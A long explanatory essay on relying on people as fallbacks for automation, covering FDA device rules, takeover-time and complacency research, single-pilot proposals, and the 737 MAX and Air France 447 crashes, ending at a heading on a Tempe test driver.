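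Simulations probably underestimate complacency because a participant testing a device for an afternoon expects a problem, unlike a nurse who has used it for six months without one. A later section covers experiments on how attention declines.

The FDA suggests that training let users practise with failed automation, failed alarms and rare emergencies. It may even be important for trainees to experience complacency and automation bias themselves, because someone who has missed a simulated fault by trusting the machine may check more carefully afterwards.

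Device reviewers ask more directly than aviation regulators for tests with representative users. Neither assigns people a general probability of failure, and device tests are often too small to establish one. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) for the sedation machine Sedasys lists a usability test with 25 nurses. Even if none of the 25 had made a mistake, the true failure rate could have been as high as 11%.

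### A sensor that can drive an insulin pump

Unlike the general guidance, the rule for glucose sensors contains accuracy figures. The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) added section 862.1355 to title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The section covers sensors that can send their readings to other devices, including automated insulin systems. Makers must compare the sensor's readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. The table shows the requirements for adults, with glucose in milligrams per decilitre of blood (mg/dL).

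| Sensor reading | Share of readings that must be close | Share that must not be badly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | Over 85% within 15 mg/dL | Over 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | Over 70% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | Over 80% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |
| All readings | Over 87% within 20% | |

The lower one-sided 95% confidence bound has to exceed each figure, so a good average in a small study isn't enough. For the 99% requirements, the minimum is again 299 independent readings without a larger error. In practice, a study needs more, because readings taken minutes apart from the same person aren't independent.

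The rule also limits errors that could lead to the wrong treatment. When the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL, no matching blood value in the study may be above 180, and when it reads above 180, none may be below 70. No more than 1% of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL per minute when it is actually falling by more than 2, and the same limit applies in the other direction.

These requirements are stricter than a single accuracy figure, but they still permit some large errors. A sensor that takes a reading every five minutes takes 288 a day, so if 1% were wrong by more than 40%, there would be about three such errors a day. A controller might smooth out three isolated errors, but three in a row could affect its doses for 15 minutes.

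Sorting the results by the sensor's reading also means that no row of the table directly limits how many real lows the sensor may miss. The first row limits only how wrong the sensor may be when it reads low. If a person's blood glucose is 65 and the sensor reads 90, the error is 38%, which counts as within 40%. A low-glucose alarm set at 70 would not sound. If the sensor has alerts, the label must report missed ones, but the rule sets no maximum for them.

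The sensor must not have gaps in its data that would prevent connected devices from working as intended, and the maker must run a usability study. Meeting the rule doesn't automatically qualify a sensor to control a pump. Under the same section, the FDA has a category for sensors that inform a person's decisions but are not intended for automated dosing.

### The controller

The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) added a separate rule for the controller, section 862.1356, to the regulations. The rule dates from the agency's authorisation of Tandem's Control-IQ software in December 2019.

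This rule requires the maker to provide clinical data that the FDA considers appropriate for the intended use, but it sets no accuracy figure. A laboratory can measure the correct value for a sensor reading, but whether a dose was right depends partly on what the patient eats and does afterwards. The label must report harms seen in the study, such as severe low glucose and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids caused by too little insulin.

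The maker must also

- show in a human factors study that intended users can operate the controller safely;
- provide a training plan for users and clinicians;
- maintain safe treatment when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump, and when contact returns; and
- store a record of commands, faults, lost connections, alarms and the user's acknowledgement of alarms.

The controller may normally use only sensors and pumps cleared under their own rules, and its maker must specify how well those devices have to perform. The stored record could help investigators measure how long users take to respond, but a half-asleep user may press the button to acknowledge an alert without treating the problem.

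The FDA's requirements reduce the risk but do not remove it. According to MobiHealthNews, the agency warned when it authorised the first controller that the system could still calculate doses incorrectly, delay insulin or deliver the wrong amount after losing communication.

### Losing the signal at night

According to Innolitics, the Omnipod 5 insulin system enters a mode called "Automated: Limited" after 20 minutes without sensor readings. In this mode, the user receives no more than her preprogrammed basal insulin, the background dose she needs even when she isn't eating. Full automation resumes when a valid reading arrives. FDA (2025) also describes a manual mode, in which the algorithm is off.

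Suppose the signal disappears at 3:00 while the user is asleep. Her glucose is 110 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL per minute. If it keeps falling at that rate, it will reach 70 by 3:20, when the limited mode begins. The pump then can't give her more than the background dose, but insulin from earlier doses is still working. Without a reading, the controller also can't detect the fall and stop the background insulin.

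The low-glucose alarm depends on the same sensor as automatic control, so she loses both at once. Only the alarm for the lost signal remains. Innolitics describes the FreeStyle Libre 3 sensor, for example, as having separate alarms for low glucose, high glucose and signal loss. To take over safely, she would have to wake up, check her glucose with a finger-prick test, eat sugar if it is low or consider insulin if it is high, and then restore the connection.

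A patient who sleeps through the alarm may still be fine, because a well-chosen background dose of insulin keeps glucose fairly steady overnight. The danger is greater if she took a large dose at bedtime or exercised that evening. Severe low glucose can also leave her unconscious or too confused to help herself, and she may have nobody else to take over.

Some controllers reduce the need to wake a sleeping user by stopping insulin themselves. The FDA's *Product Classification* describes devices that suspend and resume insulin at specified glucose thresholds. This works only while glucose readings keep arriving. Alarms also depend on working equipment to reach the user. The FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) for Medtronic's low-glucose prediction software says that the software has no interface of its own and sends its alerts through the pump or a phone app. Accidents in which glucose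 alarms failed to sound are discussed later.

### Sedasys and the person in the next room

The Sedasys machine gave patients propofol, a fast-acting sedative, during colonoscopies and examinations of the upper digestive tract. The drug's label restricts it to people trained in general anaesthesia, because too much can stop a patient's breathing. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, wanted a physician and nurse without that training to give propofol with the machine's help.

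The machine monitored breathing, blood oxygen, heart rate and blood pressure. It regularly prompted the patient to squeeze a handset and limited dose increases according to her response. If her oxygen began to fall, a yellow alarm sounded and the machine paused the drug, then resumed it at a lower rate when the problem cleared. If she stopped breathing or her oxygen fell too far, a red alarm sounded and the drug stopped until a clinician restarted it. For low blood pressure, the machine sounded an alarm but left the drug running, since stopping it might not be the right treatment.

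Clinicians could override this protection and give an extra dose even during a red alarm, although the machine warned them if the patient wasn't breathing or was short of oxygen. The only firm restriction was a 90-second wait between extra doses.

In 2007, a trial randomly assigned 1,000 patients to Sedasys or the usual sedatives. During colonoscopies, blood oxygen fell below 90% for more than 15 seconds in 5% of Sedasys patients and 15% of those given the usual sedatives. But 12 of 496 Sedasys patients became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with 5 of 504 in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, but deep sedation was an emergency that the proposed users had not been trained to handle.

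An advisory panel voted 8 to 2 for approval in May 2009, with conditions. The Gray Sheet's *J&J’s Computer-Assisted Sedation System Gets FDA Panel Nod* reported that the panel wanted a three-person team, with one member who would only monitor the device and manage the patient's airway. The FDA's device centre still refused approval, and the company won permission for a rarely used appeal. According to the FDA, the centre objected to the episodes of deep sedation and to two training programmes that no study of patient outcomes had tested.

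The FDA approved Sedasys on 3 May 2013 after requiring another human fallback. The person giving sedation needed special training and could have no other duties during the procedure, and an anaesthesia professional had to be available on site for emergencies. Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) for the SEDASYS System* announced a limited introduction from 2014. The condition made the machine safer but weakened the case for buying it, because a clinic still needed the specialist whose work the machine was meant to reduce.

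The company could try to get this restriction removed through two further studies. In the first, with 866 patients, the FDA expected staff to respond to every oxygen alarm, and a single confirmed failure could keep the restriction in place. If one patient in ten set off an alarm, there would be about 84 alarms after allowing for dropouts. Even if staff responded to every one, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 3.5%.

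The second study, of 7,430 patients, was much larger and was designed to show that anaesthesia professionals had to rescue no more than one patient in 1,000. Two rescues, or one caused by poor training, would fail the test. The FDA set a numerical limit on how often the first human fallback could fail, though only for this product. The rate is calculated across all patients, including those who never need help. If staff had to intervene for one patient in 20, one rescue per 1,000 patients would mean that 2% of their interventions failed.

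The record in Innolitics' *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* now carries the decision code APWD, which apparently means that the approval was later withdrawn.

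## How quickly do people take over, and do they stay attentive?

A person who takes over from automation has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and act. The steps can overlap, since a driver may reach for the wheel while she is still working out what has happened. Together they have to meet one condition:

**takeover time < time available**

If an automated car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) alerts its driver to a stationary lorry 150 metres ahead, it will hit the lorry in five seconds unless the driver brakes or steers around it. Stopping takes about 56 metres even with hard braking, so a driver who brakes has to start within 3.1 seconds. The driver has less time to respond than the time to the collision because the vehicle also takes time to slow down or turn.

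A loud alarm helps a driver notice the problem, but she still has to decide whether to brake or steer. Without an alarm, noticing the problem can take longer than the rest of the takeover, as it did for one crew whose autopilot rolled their airliner too slowly for them to feel it.

### What an average hides

Response times usually have a long tail, with some people taking several times longer than average. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. The table uses an invented one with a median of 3 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.6. Its last column also assumes that one person in 100 doesn't respond at all, perhaps because they are asleep.

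| Time available | Too late, if everyone eventually responds | Too late, if 1 in 100 never responds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 50% | 50.5% |
| 5 seconds | 20% | 21% |
| 10 seconds | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| 20 seconds | 0.08% | 1.1% |
| 28 seconds | 0.01% | 1.0% |

If a maker allows five seconds, one response in five comes too late, even though the average response in this distribution takes 3.6 seconds. The spread matters as much as the average. If the median stayed at 3 seconds but the log standard deviation were 0.3, only about 4% of responses would be too late.

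These figures also limit how much credit a maker could reasonably claim for human action. A person with ten seconds to respond would prevent about 44 out of 45 accidents, which is valuable but far short of the 9,999 out of 10,000 required in the earlier airliner example. Reaching that level would take 28 seconds, more than nine times the median. If one person in 100 never responds, no amount of extra time is enough, and the maker has to find a way to wake or replace that person.

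### How long drivers take

Researchers have measured takeover most often in automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants in total. In each experiment, drivers had their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals until an alert or a road hazard prompted them to take over.

The experiments yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it doesn't show that they needed 20 seconds.

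Some conditions made a large difference. The table shows the average change within experiments that compared two conditions directly.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Doing a visual task with hands free | 0.29 seconds longer |
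| Any alert instead of none | 0.58 seconds shorter |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second shorter |
| Alert with sound or vibration, not just a visual one | 1.41 seconds shorter |

The figures for closed eyes and for types of alert each come from five or fewer experiments. Handheld devices delay takeover because drivers have to move their arms from the device to the controls. In separate work that Zhang and colleagues describe, moving the arms from another task to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the alert. Making the alert clearer may therefore reduce only the shorter part of the delay.

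Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time. An earlier review found that average takeover times rose from 1.1 seconds when drivers had three seconds available to 3.0 seconds when they had seven. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position first. Liang et al. (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, likewise say that longer time budgets generally lead to slower but better takeovers. A low average takeover time can be a bad sign, because drivers respond fastest in emergencies and may then brake or steer dangerously hard.

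Even a good average takeover time from these experiments would be hard to use as a safety figure, because the measurement ends when the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button, before the action takes effect. In some experiments, turning the wheel by two degrees was enough to count as taking over.

The averages also leave out drivers who never responded. If 18 drivers out of 20 take over after an average of 2.5 seconds and the other two hit the obstacle, the reported average is still 2.5 seconds. The small benefit of having any alert, 0.58 seconds, may therefore be misleading, because an alert may matter most to drivers who would otherwise have noticed nothing.

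Most of the experiments also tested the same people more than once, and the second takeover is about a second faster than the first. A driver whose car hands over control once a year would respond more like a first-time participant. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, where drivers might respond more slowly than on a road because they know they can't get hurt. This bias would make real drivers look slower than they are, but nobody knows whether it is large enough to offset the others.

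Earlier reviews judged that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds to take over, and that ten seconds seemed to be enough. Zhang and colleagues don't recommend a figure because, they argue, whether people crash depends on the extreme cases, and averages can't show how common those are. They also found that groups with longer average takeover times varied more, so adding a fixed margin to the average would protect slow groups less well than fast ones.

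### Watching a machine that usually works

Drivers in takeover experiments often get an alert, but a person who supervises automation may have to notice its failures without one. Classic experiments show that people can be poor at detecting these failures after only 20 minutes.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults on a simple flight simulator keep a moving target centred with a joystick, manage the fuel in several tanks, and supervise automation that monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a gauge drifted from its normal position. Usually the automation detected this, turned on a red warning light and corrected the fault. When it missed a fault, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

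The participants knew that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch its mistakes. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For half of the participants, the automation caught the same number in every block, either 14 or nine. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and nine from block to block.

People who supervised the alternating automation soon caught more than 80% of the faults that it missed. Those with constant automation caught far fewer, and the gap grew over the two hours of testing. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-automation group improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

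It made no significant difference whether automation with constant reliability missed two faults per block or seven. People seem to have decided early how much attention the automation needed and stuck to that decision. Automation whose reliability kept changing prevented this complacency.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments of this kind with 40 people. The difference between constant and alternating reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught the automation's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. They neglected the gauges when other tasks competed for their attention and the automation seemed to be monitoring the gauges well, so the problem was not simply that people can't watch a gauge for half an hour.

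This finding raises a concern about fixed accuracy thresholds. A regulator wants a certified machine to perform at the same level every day, but people tended to stop checking when performance was that consistent. The regulator also wants the machine to free people for other work, and having other work was the other condition under which they missed failures.

The experiments are weaker evidence of how often a trained pilot or nurse would miss a failure, because the volunteers had little practice and even the better automation missed a fault every five minutes. Real automation fails much less often, so its supervisors get far fewer reminders to stay alert. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could remain a problem even with automation that was 99% to 100% reliable, but they didn't test this.

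Evidence from cars with partial automation, which drivers have to supervise, is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some earlier studies found drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on. They also report that some studies found the automation left drivers' mental workload too low or too high, while others found it about the same as in ordinary driving.

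### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why better automation can make the human's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which leaves operators with the situations the designers couldn't foresee or solve. Operators also have to supervise the automation, although people are bad at watching for events that almost never happen. And because the automation does the ordinary work, operators lose the practice that would prepare them for the difficult cases.

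If an autopilot fails once in 10,000 flight hours, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year will encounter a failure about every 12 years. If the autopilot were ten times more reliable, she would encounter one about every 125 years, so most pilots would retire without having seen one outside a simulator.

That improvement can still be worthwhile. With invented figures for how often pilots fail to recover:

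| | Autopilot failures per million hours | Pilot doesn't recover | Accidents per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original autopilot | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Better autopilot, equally skilled pilots | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Better autopilot, less practised pilots | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |

Flying becomes safer in both cases, but the loss of skill reduces the improvement from tenfold to twofold. If pilots failed to recover 10% of the time, the better autopilot would bring no improvement. Bainbridge's argument therefore shows that a maker can't assume people will perform as well as before when the automation improves, but it doesn't show that automation makes flying more dangerous.

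Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

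Hand-flying practice alone would leave much of the problem unaddressed. A pilot who can hold a steady course by hand may still be slow to work out which instrument is wrong, and she has to do that before she can use her flying skill.

### More automation, worse recovery

If Bainbridge is right, people will recover less well the more of the task a machine does. Researchers have tested this in simulations of work such as process control and air traffic control. One pooled analysis covers 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For example, a machine might only highlight relevant information, or it might also interpret it, choose an action or carry it out.

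The analysis measures the relationship by rank correlation, where +1 means every increase in automation improved the result, −1 means every increase made it worse, and 0 means there was no consistent relationship.

| Measure | Correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and people take over | −0.34 |
| People's awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
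| People's own ratings of their workload | −0.24 |

More automation helped people while it worked but tended to make it harder for them to recover when it stopped. Of the nine experiments on recovery, five found that more automation made it worse, three found little or no relationship, and one found that recovery improved.

The damage looked greatest when automation went from interpreting information to choosing the action. In experiments that compared systems before and after that change, the correlation with recovery was −0.90. That would be a very strong effect, but only two of those experiments measured recovery, so the finding is promising but not established. It is plausible because a person who still has to choose the action must keep following what is happening.

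Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three of the experiments used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same body of research, doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in a complex workplace. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that aren't apparent from their parts. A nuclear control room has an experienced team, written procedures and years of shared practice, while a student in an experiment has only an hour's training.

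Their objection weakens the case for applying the numbers to real work, but it doesn't give makers a reason to assume that experts are immune. If laboratory results don't carry over to a hospital or a cockpit, the maker has to test recovery there, with the people who will do the job.

### What helps

Based on the driving experiments, alerts should include sound or vibration, and drivers who may have to take over quickly should keep their hands free. Zhang and colleagues expect further refinements to alerts to help little, and recommend better preparation and training, along with longer-range sensors. At 30 metres per second, every additional 30 metres of reliable detection gives the driver another second. In the illustrative distribution, increasing the time available to take over from five seconds to ten cuts late responses from 20% to 2%.

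Practice makes people take over faster. The experiments found a one-second gain on the second takeover, in the same session or the next one, but they don't show how much of that gain would remain after six months. None of the 18 experiments on degrees of automation first trained people by letting them experience automation failures, so people with that training may recover better than those results suggest.

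Another possibility is to give people the task back from time to time. In another experiment that Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues described in 1992, participants alternated between ten minutes of doing all three simulator jobs themselves and ten minutes with one job automated. They did some of the remaining jobs better during the automated periods, and their performance showed no lasting drop when they took the automated job back. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because each job was automated for only six participants and ten minutes is too short for anyone to lose a skill.

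The same participants reported only a quarter to a half of the small irregularities in the automated jobs. So regular practice at the controls may maintain a person's ability to do the job without making them reliable at supervising the machine.

A simulator can present failures at unpredictable times, which would give pilots some of the experience that the alternating automation provided without making a certified autopilot unreliable. Designers could also let the machine interpret the data while the person chooses what to do. This saves less labour, so it suits tasks in which a late or confused takeover would do serious harm.

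### One pilot asleep

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed a much greater reduction in human attention. On long flights, one pilot would sleep during the cruise while the other flew alone with the autopilot engaged. This arrangement, which the industry calls extended minimum-crew operations, would let airlines put fewer pilots on each long flight. EASA commissioned research into whether it could be as safe as having two pilots at work.

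European guidance already allows a pilot to take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes in the cockpit, after which the pilot should have 20 minutes to wake up fully before taking control. The proposed rest periods would last two to two and a half hours. The Dutch and German aerospace centres NLR and DLR (2025) note in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that, according to earlier research, sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, may last up to 35 minutes.

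That is 700 times the three seconds that autopilot tests allow a pilot in cruise. A sleeping pilot can wake in time to help with a problem that develops over an hour, such as bad weather at the destination, but the pilot who is awake has to handle anything urgent alone. If an autopilot malfunction changes the aircraft's speed, that pilot has to respond immediately, with nobody else there to check the response.

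In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"*, Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) tested what happens when a sleeping pilot is woken early to help. They put five two-pilot crews in an Airbus A320 simulator early in the morning. In three crews, the captain had to wake the first officer 67 minutes into the rest period because the destination airport had closed. Three minutes later, an engine caught fire. The other two crews completed the whole rest period and faced the same problems about 40 minutes after it ended.

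The woken crews completed their emergency tasks about as quickly as the others. But one of the three woken first officers judged himself unfit to act, so the captain did everything himself, with more effort. One case in three is compatible with a true rate of unfitness anywhere between about 1% and 91%. The researchers had planned to test ten crews twice each but had trouble recruiting pilots. With five crews, the lack of a measured difference in speed is very weak evidence that none exists.

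Because of the airport closure, the first officer was also already awake when the fire began. If the fire had started first, the captain would have had to wake him while starting to deal with it.

Crews also said they found it hard to work together again after interrupted rest periods, partly because the sleeper had missed so much. The researchers hadn't given them a procedure for briefing the returning pilot, so a good one might help. In a second simulator study, most participants struggled to follow the rule that the woken pilot should wait before getting involved. Several thought it unrealistic to expect a captain to stay out of an emergency for a fixed time.

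That study also showed why a second pilot matters even when nothing needs a fast response. During a medical emergency in the cabin, one pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake after the other pilot returned. Pilots who ended their colleague's rest period early, when they saw the workload coming, had an easier time than those who waited. A workable procedure would therefore encourage pilots to wake their colleague before they are sure they need help.

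Staying attentive is also a problem for the pilot who stays awake. In the sleep experiment, captains rated themselves more tired and bored while alone than before or after. Manufacturers have suggested regular visits from the cabin crew and systems that detect when a pilot is incapacitated. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Aeromedical concerns about extended minimum crew operations*, object that sensors for detecting incapacitation are unavailable or too unreliable. They also argue that data from today's long flights, on which extra pilots take turns resting, can't predict how boredom or sleep inertia would affect a crew of two. The lone pilot would also have to wake the other pilot before using the toilet.

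EASA's research, which ended in June 2025, concluded that equal safety with one pilot resting "can currently not be demonstrated", according to African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. AINonline's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported the same conclusion for flights with only one pilot in current cockpits, and said EASA would need more research and new technology before it could recommend going further.

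The research didn't prove that these flights would be less safe. The manufacturers hadn't given NLR and DLR details of the systems that would support the crew during handovers, so the researchers couldn't estimate how well those systems would work. But the manufacturers are asking to remove a safeguard, so it is reasonable to expect them to supply evidence of how well the systems work. That evidence would have to cover what happens if the lone pilot collapses and the aircraft has to fly without a pilot until the other one is awake enough to take over.

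## What went wrong in accidents where the human fallback failed?

In four crashes that killed 575 people, designers had relied on a person to correct the automation or take over from it, and each time the person did not act as the designers had assumed. Unlike volunteers in a simulator, who usually suspect that something is about to go wrong, these people had no such hint. Flight recorders and in-car systems captured what they did, sometimes to a hundredth of a second.

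### The pilot Boeing had in mind

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air). If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor measured a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

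The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's assumptions about pilots in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The NTSB reported that Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, and had classified the result in normal flight as major. The FAA allows a major failure condition to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours.

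That classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily notice the trim wheel turning, the controls getting heavier or the flight path changing, and would immediately trim the nose back up. If the unwanted movement continued, they would recognise a "runaway stabilizer" and follow a memorised procedure, which includes flipping two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor and then trimming by hand. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

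Boeing had also asked pilots to assess the hazard in a simulator. But it moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating any fault that could trigger MCAS, so the pilots got only some of the cues that the accident crews later got.

| Cue | Boeing's simulator tests | Accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Nose-down trim and heavier controls | Yes | Yes |
| Control column shaking to warn of a stall | No | Yes |
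| Alerts that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed | No | Yes |

This omission mattered because MCAS relied on a single sensor. If that sensor wrongly read high, it could trigger MCAS, a false stall warning and the disagreement alerts. Pilots would then have to pick out the trim problem from several others.

The assumed response also made it easier to justify using one sensor, because the FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures doesn't cover a failure condition classified as major. The FAA later included the single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands among the safety issues it wanted Boeing to address (FAA, 2021).

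### Three crews with the same problem

On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20° higher than the right one. The captain's control column began shaking during takeoff, and his airspeed and altitude readings differed from the first officer's. The first officer asked air traffic control what altitude and speed the radar showed.

When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS trimmed it down again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive, then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered it each time, but not fully the last few times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

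This crew noticed the movement and corrected it repeatedly. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabiliser. But MCAS stopped whenever the pilots used their trim switches and started again five seconds later. These interruptions may have made the fault harder to recognise, because each correction seemed to work.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft on its previous flight. The sensor readings differed in the same way, and the column shook throughout. That crew also countered several nose-down movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he turned it off again. The crew worked through three checklists and trimmed by hand until they landed.

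On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59° higher than the right one shortly after takeoff. After the flaps retracted, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly corrected it. After MCAS trimmed the nose down a second time, the crew discussed the cutout switches and, judging by the flight data, used them.

Using the cutout switches was part of the procedure Boeing had counted on, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and the crew had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder captured two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the switches were no longer in the cutout position. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the aircraft pitched down. All 157 people on board died.

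### Did the pilots or the designers fail?

Boeing's critics have to explain why one crew landed safely with the same fault. The FAA had also ordered a change to the flight manual after the first crash, four months before the Ethiopian one. The revised manual described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to leave the stabilizer trim switches in cutout for the rest of the flight.

The NTSB drew a different lesson from the three flights, concluding that Boeing hadn't adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. The crews had responded in different ways, and none had responded as Boeing assumed. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider the effects of such alerts. Its report relied on the preliminary accident reports and, according to NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt, did not analyse the pilots' own actions.

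The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), an FAA-chartered panel of regulators from several countries, published another report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Reuters quoted its finding that the certification documents had not evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function". Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 MAX details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reported that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about the system. The panel also criticised the FAA for knowing too little about MCAS and being too little involved, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), and found "undue pressures" on the Boeing staff who did certification work.

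Boeing assumed that ordinary pilots would respond immediately and correctly. The crews may have made mistakes, but that wouldn't justify the assumption. Even the crew that landed safely countered several movements before identifying the problem. A manufacturer that relies on every crew to diagnose a problem quickly has to allow for pilots who take as long as these did.

### Air France 447

The NTSB compared the confusing alerts on the 737 MAX with those on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. The automation played a different role on flight 447, where the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the aircraft themselves.

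The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night, and the captain had just left the cockpit to rest. Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with less protection against stalling. France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, says the safety model relied on pilots to diagnose such a loss of airspeed readings quickly and, where necessary, set a safe pitch and thrust.

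| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The pilot flying takes the controls and soon pulls the nose up |
| 11 seconds | The other pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand display shows a valid speed again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously, and the pilot flying adds thrust and pulls up |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns to find the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
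| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings end |

All 228 people on board died. The pilot acted at once, which would count as an excellent takeover in the driving experiments because they time only the first action. Within 11 seconds, his colleague had correctly identified that the airspeed readings were missing. But neither of them called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and in less than a minute the aircraft had left the range of conditions in which it could fly safely.

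The pilot might have needed to do very little. The BEA explains that the aircraft would have stayed almost level without any nose-up or nose-down input. He needed to keep the wings level, but moderate inputs would have done that. Instead, he moved the stick from side to side almost as far as it would go while also pulling the nose up.

The BEA gives several possible reasons. The disconnection completely surprised the pilots, and turbulence made the aircraft harder to handle. The computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed, but the messages on the screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. The pilot who wasn't flying read these messages out in a disorganised way, which took up time and attention. Guidance bars on the main display also disappeared and reappeared several times, and may have encouraged the other pilot to make the wrong inputs.

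The two copilots' training had not prepared them for this. They had practised stalls at low altitude, when they knew the warning was coming. Neither had been trained in flight at high altitude to fly by hand or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

### A warning that rewarded the wrong action

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. The computers were designed to reject the angle-of-attack reading whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, and the warning could not sound without a valid reading.

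Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but when the pilot flying did this, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice, he seems to have reacted by pulling up, and the warning stopped again. The captain returned at about the time the warning first stopped. The BEA thinks the intermittent warning made the situation much harder for the captain to analyse, though by then it was probably too late to recover.

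An alarm can be accurate whenever it sounds and still mislead people when it stops. A test that checked only whether the alarm sounded at the start of a stall would have missed this problem.

The BEA describes the pilots' inputs as inappropriate, but concludes that another crew might well have ignored the first brief stall warnings too. In earlier incidents with unreliable speeds, other crews had failed to react as expected to a stall warning and tended to think it was false. The BEA makes no such claim about the long nose-up inputs that followed, so the evidence doesn't show that an average crew would have crashed.

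The manufacturer, the airline and the authorities already knew that ice crystals could block the probes. Air France fitted a different probe to the first of its aircraft on 30 May, the day before flight 447 took off. EASA had reviewed earlier icing events but decided not to make the change compulsory. According to the BEA, all of them considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and no known incident had taken an aircraft far off its flight path. They relied on crews to follow that procedure, even though earlier crews had repeatedly failed to do so.

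### The test driver in Tempe

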